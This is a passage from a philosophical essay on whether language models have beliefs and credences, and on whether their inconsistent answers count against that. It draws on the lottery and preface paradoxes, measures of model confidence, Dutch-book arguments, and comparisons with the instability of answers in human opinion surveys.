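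If the author believed both a claim and its negation, however, exactly one of the two would be true. The pair would score 1 − 19 = −18 points whatever the facts are, so she would do better to believe neither. Easwaran calls a set of beliefs coherent if no alternative is sure to do at least as well and might do better. The author's 501 beliefs are coherent in this sense, but any set containing a claim and its negation is not, as long as an error loses more points than a truth gains. For Easwaran, inconsistency matters only when it guarantees a worse score.

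A critic could object that adding up the scores of separate beliefs assumes that consistency has no value of its own. Dorst, who derives the same threshold, argues that the result holds without this assumption. He wants to reduce belief to credence, while Easwaran treats beliefs as real and probabilities as a convenient summary of them. Easwaran's version is useful for language models because it lets us show that a pattern of outright beliefs is reasonable without first settling whether models have credences.

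### A model that admits to making mistakes

Suppose the assistant writes a guide to the region's bridges that makes 500 claims, and adds that some of them are wrong. This is the preface paradox again, and if the author's position is reasonable, so is the assistant's. Saying only that the guide *may* contain errors would be consistent, since every claim could still be true.

The admission might also be a habit from training that expresses no belief. The dispatcher could check whether it depends on how many claims the assistant has made. If the assistant is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it should be 95% sure that it has made a mistake somewhere only after about 300 claims. An assistant that says "some of this is wrong" after telling him only the capital of France is either reciting a learned phrase or badly wrong about its own accuracy.

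The paradoxes also affect how we should read tests of logical consistency. If a model taking Ward and colleagues' entailment test has a credence of 0.7 in each of the two premises, the probability of the conclusion could be as low as 0.4, so a sensible model forced to answer yes or no could accept both premises and reject the conclusion. Forcing an answer in effect lowers the threshold for acceptance to one half, and at that threshold three claims are enough for an inconsistency. Goldstein's example of a bridge with at most one fault, where the model answered no, no and yes, is a lottery of this size. If the model could also answer "I don't know", and answered yes or no only when it was at least 95% sure, the contradiction would disappear.

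The lottery and preface paradoxes don't excuse an assistant that says the bridge is safe and also says that it isn't. The two claims' probabilities add up to 1, so they cannot both be above one half, let alone above 0.95. Nor do the paradoxes excuse an assistant that says the bridge can carry ten tonnes but not eight, since the bridge is at least as likely to carry eight as ten. The same applies if the assistant's answer changes when the dispatcher rewords the question without changing its meaning. The assistant might have other excuses, such as that its credence changed between the two answers or that it chose its words at random.

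So the fact that the thousands of things a model would say cannot all be true doesn't show that it has no beliefs. Even philosophers who think the author in the preface paradox should be consistent don't doubt that she has beliefs. Makinson calls her set of beliefs irrational, and Pollock would have her give one of them up, which she can only do if she has it. But critics of model belief seldom rely on inconsistencies spread over hundreds of claims. Their evidence is mostly about reworded questions, reversed comparisons and answers that change under pressure, where two answers are enough for a contradiction. The paradoxes weaken almost none of this evidence.

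## Degrees of belief and whether a model's can be coherent

Two contradictory answers can both come from one moderate credence, though they can't both express high confidence. The haulage firm's seven yeses and three noes about the bridge, for example, might come from a credence of 0.7. Credences might therefore excuse contradictions between two answers, which the lottery and preface paradoxes can't do. But anyone who offers this excuse has to say what in the model counts as a credence of 0.7. They also have to accept a new standard, because credences ought to obey the rules of probability, and a model could break those too.

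### Three places to look for a credence

Keeling and Street's *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) describes three methods researchers use to estimate a model's confidence. They can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, ask it the question many times and count the answers, or look at the probability it gives to "yes" as the next word after the question. Suppose the dispatcher tries all three on the bridge and gets 85%, seven yeses in ten, and 0.95. He can't treat these as three measurements of the same quantity, because each depends on something besides the model's confidence.

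A model's next-word probability measures how the text is likely to continue, not how likely a claim is to be true. A forecaster who thinks rain is 70% likely, and who must answer yes or no, will say yes every time, so a model that predicted her words perfectly would give "yes" a probability of 1. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) similarly distinguishes the probability that best fits the training text from the credence that a deployed system ought to have. A bookmaker who asks the system the same question in two formats can profit from any gap between its answers, whatever the cause.

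How often a model gives an answer depends partly on the settings that govern how it picks its words, such as temperature. At a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, a model that assigns "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3 says yes 70% of the time. At 0.5 the same model says yes about 84% of the time, and at 2 about 60%. Since the user chooses the temperature, Keeling and Street doubt that these frequencies can be the model's credences. They suggest keeping the temperature at 1 and sampling from the whole distribution, which removes the distortion. Even then, they know of no mechanism that would make the frequencies track a credence.

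The number a model states for its confidence depends partly on chance, as does any text it writes. Keeling and Street extend this worry to numbers that a model states after reasoning. They also point out that models learn to imitate human language, so a model might write "85%" because a knowledgeable person would. However, people's reports of their own confidence also vary, and Keeling and Street allow that a hundred reports clustered around 95% might indicate a credence of about 95%.

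When a model reasons before answering, the next word after the question begins the reasoning, so its probability doesn't measure how likely the model is to answer yes. Researchers have to estimate that likelihood by sampling responses and counting how often the reasoning ends in a yes. Two of the three methods, reading the probability directly and sampling answers, therefore become the same method.

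Different ways of measuring a model's confidence can disagree badly. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) compared three of them on Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open model that reasons before it answers. The model answered 1,500 factual questions sixteen times each. The paper scored each answer by the confidence the model stated, by the probability it gave to "true" when asked to check the answer, and by the share of the sixteen answers that agreed. Rival answers to one question can't all be right, so the confidence in them should add up to no more than 1. The stated confidences added up to about 6 on average, because the model was almost certain of nearly every answer it had just given. The shares add up to 1 automatically. They were much better than the other two measures at telling right answers from wrong ones. A right answer outscored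 a wrong one about 83% of the time by share, against 56% for stated confidence and 60% for the probability of "true", where chance is 50%.

This is a good reason to use agreement between samples when deciding whether to trust an answer, but a weaker reason to call the shares credences, since a useful warning signal needn't be a state of belief. Matta and colleagues accept that treating the shares as credences requires assuming that the model's answers vary exactly as its confidence does, which they call sampling faithfulness.

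### Credence as assent and dissent

Thomas Hofweber and colleagues propose a definition in *Are language models rational?* that uses the next-word probabilities but corrects for stray answers. They ask the model "Is it the case that the bridge is safe?" and add up the probabilities of every way of assenting, such as "yes", "yeah" and "indeed". They do the same for the ways of dissenting. The credence is then

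credence = assent ÷ (assent + dissent).

If an assistant asked whether a bridge is safe gives a probability of 0.6 to assent, 0.15 to dissent and 0.25 to replies such as "As an AI, I can't comment", its credence that the bridge is safe is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.15), or 0.8. Dividing by the total for assent and dissent avoids counting a reluctance to discuss bridges as doubt about their safety.

Keeling and Street considered a formula of this form in 2024 and rejected it. They object that "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure" neither assent nor dissent but still express an attitude to the question, unlike a random word such as "triangle". Suppose a cautious assistant answers "probably" with probability 0.95, "yes" with probability 0.05 and never "no". The formula counts only "yes" and "no", so it gives the assistant a credence of 1, although the assistant almost always hedges.

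Hofweber and colleagues deliberately exclude hedged answers from their definition of credence. They think a rational speaker's hedges should match its credence, so the two must be defined separately to be compared. They suggest reading "I am quite sure that the bridge is safe" as "The bridge is safe, and I am quite sure of it", and counting only the first half. That works for strong expressions of confidence, but "probably" contains no plain yes to split off.

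Keeling and Street also object that "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" can produce different probabilities, and nothing makes one wording the correct one. Hofweber and colleagues answer a similar worry about negation. Their definition doesn't require the model to assent to "the bridge is not safe" as strongly as it dissents from "the bridge is safe". If the two differ, the model still has credences, but they are irrational. This answer is harder to apply to two wordings that mean the same thing, because the model would then have two credences in one claim. Averaging over many wordings would produce a single number, but Keeling and Street would want an independent reason to think that this number measured a credence.

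The formula can't show that a model has beliefs, because it would give the coin-tossing machine a credence of ½ in everything, including the claim that the bridge is both safe and unsafe. Hofweber and colleagues settle whether a model has beliefs separately. They also limit the credences they assign to what a model reveals in its answers, so the formula doesn't apply to a model that lies.

Keeling and Street conclude that models may have credences, that the evidence is inconclusive, and that the usual methods of measuring credences might mislead even if models have them. The last point is also a problem for critics of model belief, because if none of the methods tracks a model's credences, incoherent measurements don't show that the credences are incoherent.

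### Which models ought to be coherent

Hofweber and colleagues distinguish irrational systems, such as a person with contradictory beliefs, from arational ones, such as a toaster, to which the norms of rationality don't apply. They think a language model can be either, depending on its training.

A model that has only been pretrained has the task of predicting text, and people contradict one another in text. If the text is contradictory enough, such a model might assent to both "the bridge is safe" and "the bridge is not safe" with a strength of 0.6 each and still predict text well. In their view, its internal states also aren't beliefs, because a belief is defective if it is false, whereas these states are defective only if they predict text badly.

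Post-training can change this. If developers reward truthful answers, the model's internal states gain the added function of being accurate, and can become beliefs. Coherence then matters for accuracy, as the philosopher James Joyce argued in 1998. The inaccuracy of a credence can be measured by squaring its distance from the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Credences of 0.6 that the bridge is safe and 0.6 that it isn't have a total inaccuracy of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not the bridge is safe, while credences of 0.5 and 0.5 total 0.5 either way. Joyce showed that for any credences that break the rules of probability, some coherent credences are more accurate whatever the truth turns out to be, so a believer that aims at accuracy has reason to avoid incoherence.

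One could object that human raters reward what they believe is true, and their beliefs are sometimes false. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to the old question of whether perception connects people with the world or only with how it appears. They also admit that post-training doesn't cancel the pressure to predict contradictory text, so a chatbot that contradicts itself may be failing to be truthful because it is succeeding at predicting text. To separate this cause of contradiction from others, they want experiments on models trained on artificial text with a known amount of contradiction.

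On this account, coherence is a standard that believers ought to meet, and a model can fall short of it and still believe things. The argument from inconsistency depends on the stronger claim that a system which falls far enough short of it has no beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues do not support that claim, but Goldstein comes close to making it.

### From next-word probabilities to losing bets

Goldstein tries to show that a next-word predictor will be incoherent even if it is ideal in other respects. He assumes that its probabilities fit the meanings of the questions, so that the answer "yes" to "Is A true?" is as probable as the answer "no" to "Is A not true?" He then asks what happens when the system turns those probabilities into words.

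In the example of the bridge with at most one fault, "yes" has a probability of 0.4 for the deck, 0.4 for a pier and 0.8 for one or the other. Always picking the most likely answer yields no, no and yes, which is a contradiction. If the system samples each answer separately, it gives that trio 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 28.8% of the time. It also contradicts itself when it answers yes for the deck, a pier or both but no for "one or the other" (0.64 × 0.2 = 12.8% of the time), and when it answers yes to all three (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 12.8% of the time), because the bridge has at most one fault. Altogether, 54.4% of the trios are contradictory.

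Goldstein accepts that some philosophers won't object to this, since they think a rational person may give the most likely answer to each question. So he turns to stated probabilities. Suppose the model's words reflect three hypotheses about how likely the faults are.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Fault in the deck | Fault in a pier | Fault in either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
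| P2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| P3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each hypothesis is coherent. The model's most likely answer for the deck is 30%, with a probability of 0.4, and its most likely answer for a pier is 40%. But its most likely answer for "the deck or a pier" is 30%, because P2 and P3 both give that figure and together outweigh P1. A person with the same uncertainty would average the hypotheses and answer 21%, 25% and 46%, where the first two add up to the third.

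If the model bets at the prices it states, it will pay $30 for a bet that wins $100 if the deck is faulty and $40 for the same bet on a pier. It will also sell, for $30, a bet that wins $100 if either is faulty. It has then paid out $40 more than it has received. If one of them is faulty, it wins $100 and owes $100, and if neither is, it wins and owes nothing. So as long as they are not both faulty, it loses $40 either way. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

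Cyclic choices arise in the same way. Suppose the assistant ranks three routes, and its words reflect a 0.4 probability that the right order is ABC and a 0.2 probability for each of BCA, CAB and CBA. The orders that put A above B have a total probability of 0.6, as do those that put B above C and those that put C above A. Asked about two routes at a time, the assistant prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone could therefore charge it a small fee for each switch to a route it prefers, and repeat the cycle indefinitely.

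### What Goldstein concludes about belief

Goldstein allows that a creature can have beliefs despite an incoherent preference. Human preferences may sometimes be circular too, and he allows that a person's credences could be whichever ones fit most of that person's choices. Whether the failures count against belief depends on what best explains them. If an animal made the best choice 95% of the time and chose at random otherwise, an observer should say that it acts on its beliefs and desires, with some noise. If it made mistakes of a few recognisable kinds, an observer should still say that it acts on its beliefs and desires, and list its biases.

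In his view, neither description suits a language model, because it is better described as producing words according to their probabilities. Its contradictions are the normal result of that process, so nobody needs to explain them as noise in a system of beliefs.

But this description fits every answer a model could give, and it predicts none of them until someone computes the probabilities. It is accurate but hardly tractable by Lederman and Mahowald's standard. "The assistant thinks the bridge is strong enough" gives a less precise prediction, but a dispatcher can use it. A neural explanation of people would also account for their contradictions, and we don't conclude from this that people have no beliefs.

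The contrast with people may also be weaker than Goldstein thinks. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, cites work that attributes people's incoherent probability judgements to sampling in the mind. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found the same signatures of incoherence in language models asked about events described in the prompt. In the experiments of *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the probabilities that a decision model called Jev gave to two complementary hypotheses missed their proper total by 0.064 on average, and the error rose to 0.141 with three hypotheses, a pattern psychologists have also described in human judgement. If sampling makes people incoherent too, a model's sampling is no special reason to deny it beliefs.

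### Three replies, and models that reason first

One of three objections Goldstein raises to his own argument is that his examples put each question in a new conversation. Within a single conversation, the model has access to its earlier answers of 30% and 40%, and if it is certain of the rules of probability, it will then answer 70%. He accepts that this removes the barrier in principle, though the beliefs may then belong to the conversation rather than the model.

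Another objection is that a model might have coherent credences internally even though its words are incoherent. Goldstein imagines a person trapped inside a model who can control only the probabilities of its next words. The person would still have beliefs, and might try to signal them by making the first letters of the bets spell "help". But Goldstein sees no evidence of such an agent in real models, and he doubts that their internal probabilities play the role of beliefs. People choose what seems most valuable given their beliefs, whereas a model produces words in proportion to their probability. Probability and value also combine differently. The probability of a fault in the deck or a pier is the sum of the two probabilities, while the value of "route A or route B" is the average of the routes' values, weighted by how likely each is.

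This reply is stronger for a model that has only been pretrained. As Hofweber and colleagues explain, post-training raises the probability of words that earn a reward, so the probabilities no longer just predict text. If developers reward an assistant for recommending safe routes, the probability that it recommends a route will partly reflect how good the route is. Goldstein concedes that a network could in principle compute values internally and adjust its next-word probabilities to match.

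The last objection is that a model might avoid incoherence by having unusual probabilities. After answering that the deck has no fault and that a pier has no fault, it could give a probability of 1 to answering "no" when asked whether either has one. Or it could be certain which credence to state, as people usually are about their own. Goldstein replies that training discourages both. If the training text contains many claims that one fault or another exists, a model that never predicts such claims will predict badly. Training also penalises extreme probabilities, so he expects a model's words about likelihood to vary as much as its other words.

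That seems too pessimistic about models that reason before they answer. Such a model can write down the three hypotheses, average them, and reach "21% + 25% =", after which the next figure is almost certain to be 46%, just as "4" is almost certain to follow "2 + 2 =". A next-word predictor spreads its probability widely only when the preceding text leaves the next word open, and good reasoning narrows the possibilities. Goldstein's example requires the most likely of the three hypotheses to have a weight below one half, and a model that states their average almost every time doesn't meet that condition.

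Randomness in the reasoning may still produce 21% in one conversation and 24% in another. So the argument applies to these models, since any variation between samples will usually break the rules to some degree, but it doesn't show how large the violation will be. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* includes a known theorem that makes the size precise. If a bookmaker's bets can pay out no more than a fixed total, the largest profit he can guarantee, as a share of that total, equals the distance from the model's prices to the nearest coherent ones, measured by the biggest change to any one price. In Goldstein's example, the prices of $30, $40 and $30 each have to move by about $13.33, so a bookmaker with a total of $100 can guarantee a profit of $13.33. If every price were within a cent of coherence, he could guarantee no more than a cent. An agent with such prices would be incoherent in Goldstein's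 sense, but an interpreter would have no trouble working out its credences.

### How incoherent recent models are

Potash tested seven recent models, all of which reason before answering. Each question came with a short set of records, such as an inspection log or the past accuracy of several sources, and the answer depended on something the model had to infer from them. Suppose a model is 60% sure from an inspector's record that he is careful. It thinks a bridge he has passed is 90% likely to be sound if he is careful and 50% likely if he isn't. It should then think the bridge is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74% likely to be sound. Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, as Goldstein's argument requires. He then compared the direct answer with the one calculated from the parts.

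On average, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the calculated ones by 1.5 percentage points and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. The other five models had larger gaps, and Claude Haiku 5.5's was equivalent to about nine points for a probability near 50%. Longer reasoning wasn't associated with greater coherence. The two most coherent models used about 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while some of the less coherent ones used thousands.

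Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate answers that vary from judgements that conflict. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of its incoherence. Gemini's gaps tended to stay on the same side of zero for a given question, so averaging would not help. Only persistent gaps are good evidence that a model's credences conflict, because a model with steady, coherent credences could produce scattered gaps by reporting them noisily.

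The two best results are the strongest evidence so far against the claim that models' credences must be badly incoherent. But the models were given all the evidence. All seven were almost perfectly coherent on plain calculations with every number stated. On claims made up of several linked parts, though, Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers tended to be higher than the calculated ones even when the prompt gave every number, and DeepSeek V4-Pro also had persistent gaps under that condition. The test provides less evidence about opinions that a model brings from its training, or about forecasts. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) found that coherence varies considerably between recent models when they forecast sets of events. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, became less coherent as the forecasts covered more days and more assets.

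Matta and colleagues report worse results, but their test has a flaw. They compared two-step questions, such as "When was the designer of this bridge born?", with the second step alone, "When was Mary Smith born?", where Smith is the designer. They reasoned that a model should be at least as confident about the easier question, but Qwen was less confident about it 31% of the time, measured by agreement between samples. However, a model might wrongly believe that Bob Jones designed the bridge, know exactly when Jones was born, and have no idea when Smith was. It would then be more confident about the two-step question without breaking any rule of probability. Chance also accounts for some of the 31%. If a model would give its most common answer to each question 80% of the time, and each question were sampled sixteen times, the two-step question would show more agreement about 41% of the time.

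*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* trained probes on the internals of 12 open models, released in 2024 and early 2025, to estimate how strongly each model treated a statement as true, false or neither. It also probed conditional statements of the form "Given this, that", and checked whether the three sets of probabilities for a pair of statements were coherent together. At most 0.21% of the pairs were exactly coherent. However, the typical adjustment needed to make them coherent was 1.5 percentage points for statements about the locations of cities, 5.2 for medical statements and 6.2 for definitions of words. The result for cities is about as close to exact coherence as one could expect of any measured quantity.

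The same researchers adapted Leitgeb's idea that a belief should survive learning other things. They took as given each of the other claims the model didn't reject, and scored a belief's stability as the share of those claims that left it above the model's threshold for belief. They then paired beliefs that a model held with similar confidence and challenged each one three times in conversation. The less stable belief changed more, on average, in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, though the difference was clearly more than chance in only 11. The stability scores depend heavily on how they are estimated, so they are better for ranking beliefs than for measuring the stability of any one belief.

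Developers may be able to train models to be coherent. In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta and colleagues describe a method that penalises a model whenever a bookmaker could exploit its stated confidence. The method improved coherence more than training for accuracy did, including on kinds of question outside the training set. This counts against the idea that the design of language models fixes how incoherent they are. Training for coherence wouldn't by itself give a model credences, though. A short program that assigned ½ to every simple claim, treated the claims as independent and calculated all other probabilities from those assumptions would be perfectly coherent without having any opinions about what the claims describe.

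## Unstable answers in human surveys

Critics who deny that models have beliefs because models are inconsistent need a standard of consistency that ordinary people meet. Since the 1940s, political scientists have interviewed the same people more than once and compared their answers. People often change their answers, and researchers still disagree about why.

### Converse's panel

The best-known evidence comes from a panel survey in which University of Michigan researchers interviewed nearly 2,000 American adults in 1956 and interviewed them again in 1958 and 1960. They read out statements about policy, for instance that the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, and asked people how much they agreed.

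The political scientist Philip Converse found that only about 13 in 20 people took the same side on a typical statement in two successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. People's attachment to a political party was much steadier.

Converse tested whether people had changed their minds by comparing answers two years apart with answers four years apart. On the statement about power and housing, the correlation between answers in 1956 and 1958 was 0.24, where 1 would mean that people kept the same positions and 0 would mean that the earlier answers did not help predict the later ones. If opinions had been drifting gradually, the correlation over four years should have been about 0.24 × 0.24, or 0.06. Instead, answers from 1956 predicted answers in 1960 about as well as answers from 1958 did.

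Converse explained this with what he called a "black and white" model. In this model, some people hold a fixed opinion and always give it, while everyone else has no opinion on the question and answers at random. These random answers are called nonattitudes, and they are as similar after four years as after two.

The model also predicts that anyone who changed sides between 1956 and 1958 was answering at random, so these people's answers from 1958 and 1960 should be uncorrelated. Those who stayed on one side should be a mix of people with fixed opinions and people who gave the same answer twice by chance, and Converse calculated that the correlation for this group should be 0.47. The actual correlations were 0.004 and 0.49. The model fitted other statements less well, and Converse thought that a few people had really changed their minds on those. He concluded that fewer than 20% of Americans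 had an opinion on the power and housing question.

People sometimes give opinions they can't have held beforehand. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about the "Public Affairs Act", which didn't exist. About a third gave an opinion on it, but far fewer did when the question first invited them to say that they had no opinion. The study doesn't show how many answers about real policies are nonattitudes. The answers about the fictional act also may not have been random, since someone who distrusts the government might oppose any law with that name, and would oppose it again a month later.

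### Vague questions and mixed feelings

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, estimated how much error vague questions introduce and concluded that it accounts for nearly all the inconsistency in Converse's data. Someone with a settled view on housing policy still has to decide what "things like electric power and housing" includes, and may decide differently two years later. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, which used the same panel, also rejected Converse's conclusion, partly because a person with an attitude can still give different answers over time.

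Converse answered the complaint about bad questions by looking at people who had raised a subject themselves elsewhere in the interview. Their answers to the standard question on that subject were substantially steadier than the public's as a whole, and began to approach the steadiness of party loyalty. Since the wording was the same for everyone, much of the instability seemed to come from people who didn't care about the subject.

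In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue that most people have several conflicting considerations about an issue. They reject Converse and Achen's shared assumption that a person normally has either one opinion on an issue or none. When an interviewer asks a question, people average whichever considerations come to mind, and they are more likely to think of ones they have considered recently.

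One teacher told an interviewer that the government should spend more because the country faced a crisis in education. A month later the teacher wanted cuts because the government was too big, and didn't mention schools. Neither answer was a guess or a misreading. In the same survey, when interviewers asked people to say what came to mind before they answered, roughly 75% showed some conflict on each of three issues.

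This account explains why the order of questions matters. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans would admit communist reporters to the United States. When interviewers first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters, which most people favoured, the figure rose to 73%. The earlier question presumably made people think about fairness. Such effects also occur among well-informed people, so a lack of opinions can't fully explain them.

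Zaller and Feldman have weaker evidence that these considerations cause the answers. People's remarks matched their answers more closely when they made the remarks after answering than before. That could be because people who have just given an answer look for reasons that support it.

### People who flip without changing their minds

Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, avoided the long gap between interviews by asking the same two-option question twice in one sitting, with several similar questions in between. People usually had to choose between two imaginary candidates. In an earlier study with this design, none of 9,472 people mentioned having seen a question before. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer. In a 1948 survey of voters in Elmira, New York, the comparable figure was between 11% and 33%.

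Their experiments suggest that vague wording is not the main cause of unstable answers. They compared four older questions with versions that survey experts had improved, and found no reliable difference in how often people changed their answers. Asking the same preceding question both times didn't help either, although it should steady people's answers if that question determines which considerations come to mind. However, a single shared question may control only a few of those considerations.

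Jenke and King conclude that much of the instability is "intrinsic human stochasticity", meaning that people's choices are partly random even when their opinions aren't. In one experiment, they told people there was a three in four chance that candidate A was better for them and the country than candidate B, and asked them to vote for four separate offices. Anyone trying to choose the better candidate as often as possible should pick A every time. But across eight experiments of this kind, between 45% and 66% of people voted for a mix of A and B.

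This resembles what psychologists call probability matching, in which people choose an option about as often as they think it is right. Someone who thinks a candidate has a 75% chance of being better, and votes this way, will give different answers when asked twice 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of the time, even though their belief never changes. A language model that samples its words does much the same thing. The human result is harder to interpret, because someone who splits their votes over four offices may be hedging on purpose.

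### What a flip rate can't show

Suppose that 20% of people change their answer when an interviewer repeats a yes-or-no question. On Converse's model, only people without opinions change their answer, and they do so half the time, so 40% of people must have no opinion. Suppose instead that everyone has a fixed opinion and reports it correctly with probability *p* each time. The chance of two different answers is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 20% when *p* is about 0.89. So 20% of people would also change their answer if everyone had an opinion and misreported it about one time in nine.

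If opinions are evenly divided, a third interview doesn't help distinguish the two models, since both predict that 70% of people will give the same answer all three times. Converse's sharper test has the same weakness. Someone with a fixed opinion who changed sides between the first two interviews gave their real opinion once and the opposite once, and either was equally likely to come first. Their second answer therefore doesn't help predict their third, just as if they had been tossing coins. Converse's questions had more than two possible answers, so the two models' predictions don't match exactly, but his near-perfect result is weaker evidence for nonattitudes than it looks.

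A fourth interview does separate the two models.

| Answers over four interviews | 40% of people toss coins | Everyone has an opinion but sometimes misreports it |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 65% | 62% |
| Three of one and one of the other | 20% | 32% |
| Two of each | 15% | 6% |

Ten interviews per person would distinguish the two models. About 26% of people would split their answers 4–6, 5–5 or 6–4 under the coin-tossing model, compared with about 2% under the other. Real populations probably include some people of both kinds and many in between, so it also helps to look at other behaviour. If someone's answer on housing predicts how they vote or what they say about related policies, they didn't choose it at random.

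Converse's conclusion was also too narrow to support the argument from inconsistency. He thought most Americans had no opinion about who should supply electric power, not that they had no beliefs at all, and he noted that people who were indifferent to one issue often had firm views on another.

### Opinion surveys of language models

Researchers have given language models many of the same questionnaires. A popular one is the Political Compass Test, whose 62 statements place people on an economic scale and a social one. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that most earlier studies had forced models to choose one of the test's options. Models gave substantively different answers when they weren't forced to choose. Their answers also changed when the researchers forced the choice in a different way, paraphrased the statements, or let models reply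 at length. These results are for older models, but they started a dispute about what such tests measure.

Defenders of the test, including *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), cite evidence that a model leans the same way politically across different questionnaires. This is compatible with what Röttger and colleagues found. A model that gives the left-leaning answer to each statement with probability 0.6 will change its answer to any one statement between two attempts 48% of the time, almost as often as if it answered by coin toss. But it will give a majority of left-leaning answers on about 93% of its attempts at the whole test. A steady leaning is therefore evidence that something in the model is stable, but it doesn't show that the model believes any particular statement. The Americans Converse studied were similar, in that they had firm party loyalties but unstable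 opinions on policy.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. Neither change affects what the question means, but on a scale from 0 to 1 the models' answers often moved by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of opinion between the 15 countries in the surveys.

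That comparison makes the models look worse than it should. A country's figure averages many people's answers, so most of the instability in individual answers cancels out, and one would expect countries to differ from one another less than a single person's answers vary. A fairer comparison would make the same changes to a questionnaire for people and measure how much each person's answers change. Survey researchers have long known, for example, that the number of options on a scale affects how people answer.

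Khan and colleagues also revisited a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. When they asked GPT-4o to compare saving lives in different countries on a scale with no neutral option, it favoured some countries over others. When they added "No preference", it chose that option every time for every pair among 11 countries.

One could compare this to the imaginary law, since the form of both questions produced opinions that disappeared once people or models could decline to give one. But refusing to rank lives by nationality is itself an opinion, and many people hold it firmly. On that reading, the question is at fault, as Achen thought, because it left out the answer the model would have given. The forced answers may still matter, since they weren't random and could show a bias that affects what the model does when it has to choose.

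### Asking a model again

A dispatcher at the haulage firm can ask the assistant about the bridge in a hundred conversations with identical contexts and estimate directly how likely it is to say yes. Nobody can do this with a person, because even someone who has forgotten the question has had other thoughts since and perhaps seen the news. Survey researchers therefore have to infer from a large population how much of one person's inconsistency is noise.

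Repeating a question reveals only a limited amount about a model's opinions, because how often the answer changes depends on settings such as temperature. An assistant that gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 and "no" 0.49 will always answer "yes" under greedy selection, as if it had a fixed opinion. Under sampling, it will resemble the survey respondents who, in Converse's account, answered as if by flipping a coin. The human flip rate of 23% therefore has no direct counterpart in a model. A person in a second interview is more like a model that gets the same question in a different context, so it is fairer to compare how people's answers change over time with how a model's answers change when irrelevant details of wording and setting vary.

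Knowing the exact probability that the assistant will say yes doesn't solve Converse's problem. If it says yes half the time, it could have no opinion about the bridge, or it could have good reasons on both sides. Zaller and Feldman's teacher would give a similar mix of answers over many interviews.

Converse suggested a way to tell someone who is evenly torn from someone with no opinion. If the question becomes slightly easier to agree with, the first should agree more often, whereas the second should go on answering at random. The dispatcher could change the lorry's weight from ten tonnes to five, and then to twenty. If the assistant says yes more often for the lighter lorry and less often for the heavier one, it was taking something relevant into account.

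### Changing the question by degrees

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) reports a large test of this kind, run at the Machine Intelligence Normative Theory Lab (MINT). The researchers took outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues had asked models to choose between and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write three better and three worse variants of each, making a "ladder" of seven steps. One ladder goes from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes, through being happy, to feeling happier than ever before. The lab discarded 46 of its 146 ladders because GPT-5.5 did not reliably agree with the order of the steps or rated them unclear.

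They asked models to compare the steps of each ladder with one another and with 30 fixed outcomes from outside it. If a model prefers ordinary happiness to some outside outcome, it should also prefer intense happiness to that outcome. Otherwise its preferences form a cycle like the one in Goldstein's example of three routes. MINT's *Incoherent Values?*, a web summary of the work, gives an example in which Z.ai's GLM-4.5 was less likely to choose the greatest happiness over saving one alligator from death than to choose the level of happiness just below it.

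On average, 15 model versions ordered two steps of the same ladder correctly 97.3% of the time, so they understood which was better. But when these and a sixteenth version compared all seven steps with an outside outcome, their preference for the ladder held steady or rose at every step in only 59.5% of cases. Scores ranged from 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning to 10.1% for the sixteenth, a version of GLM-4.5 that had only been pretrained. Reasoning raised the score of all three sizes of GPT-5.4 but lowered GLM-4.5's, and larger models weren't always more coherent.

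This is a strict test, because one small dip among six upward steps counts as a failure. If each step independently had an 8% chance of a dip, a model would score about 60%. Ajayi and colleagues also fitted a simple formula, in which a model's preference rises or falls steadily with the step, to 80% of the comparisons. On the remaining comparisons, the formula gave a higher probability to a choice in favour of the ladder than to a choice against it 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% when they shuffled the steps. That is hard to reconcile with the answers being nonattitudes. The models responded to how good the outcome was, as a torn person would, but not reliably enough to avoid cycles.

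As with Converse's Americans, the results varied by subject. Models that reasoned first averaged 89% on ladders about life and species and 39% on ladders about personal freedom. A model might have fairly settled values about saving lives but not about freedom, and the 59.5% average would not show this.

Ajayi and colleagues say that a coherent agent would score close to 100%, but they didn't test people. Someone who easily ranks degrees of happiness might have no settled view on how any of them compares with an alligator's life, and might answer differently from one minute to the next. People are unlikely to come close to 100%, given Jenke and King's 23% flip rate. Until someone gives people the same ladders, the scores can't show that models fall below a standard of coherence that ordinary people meet.

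## Telling a performance error from a missing belief
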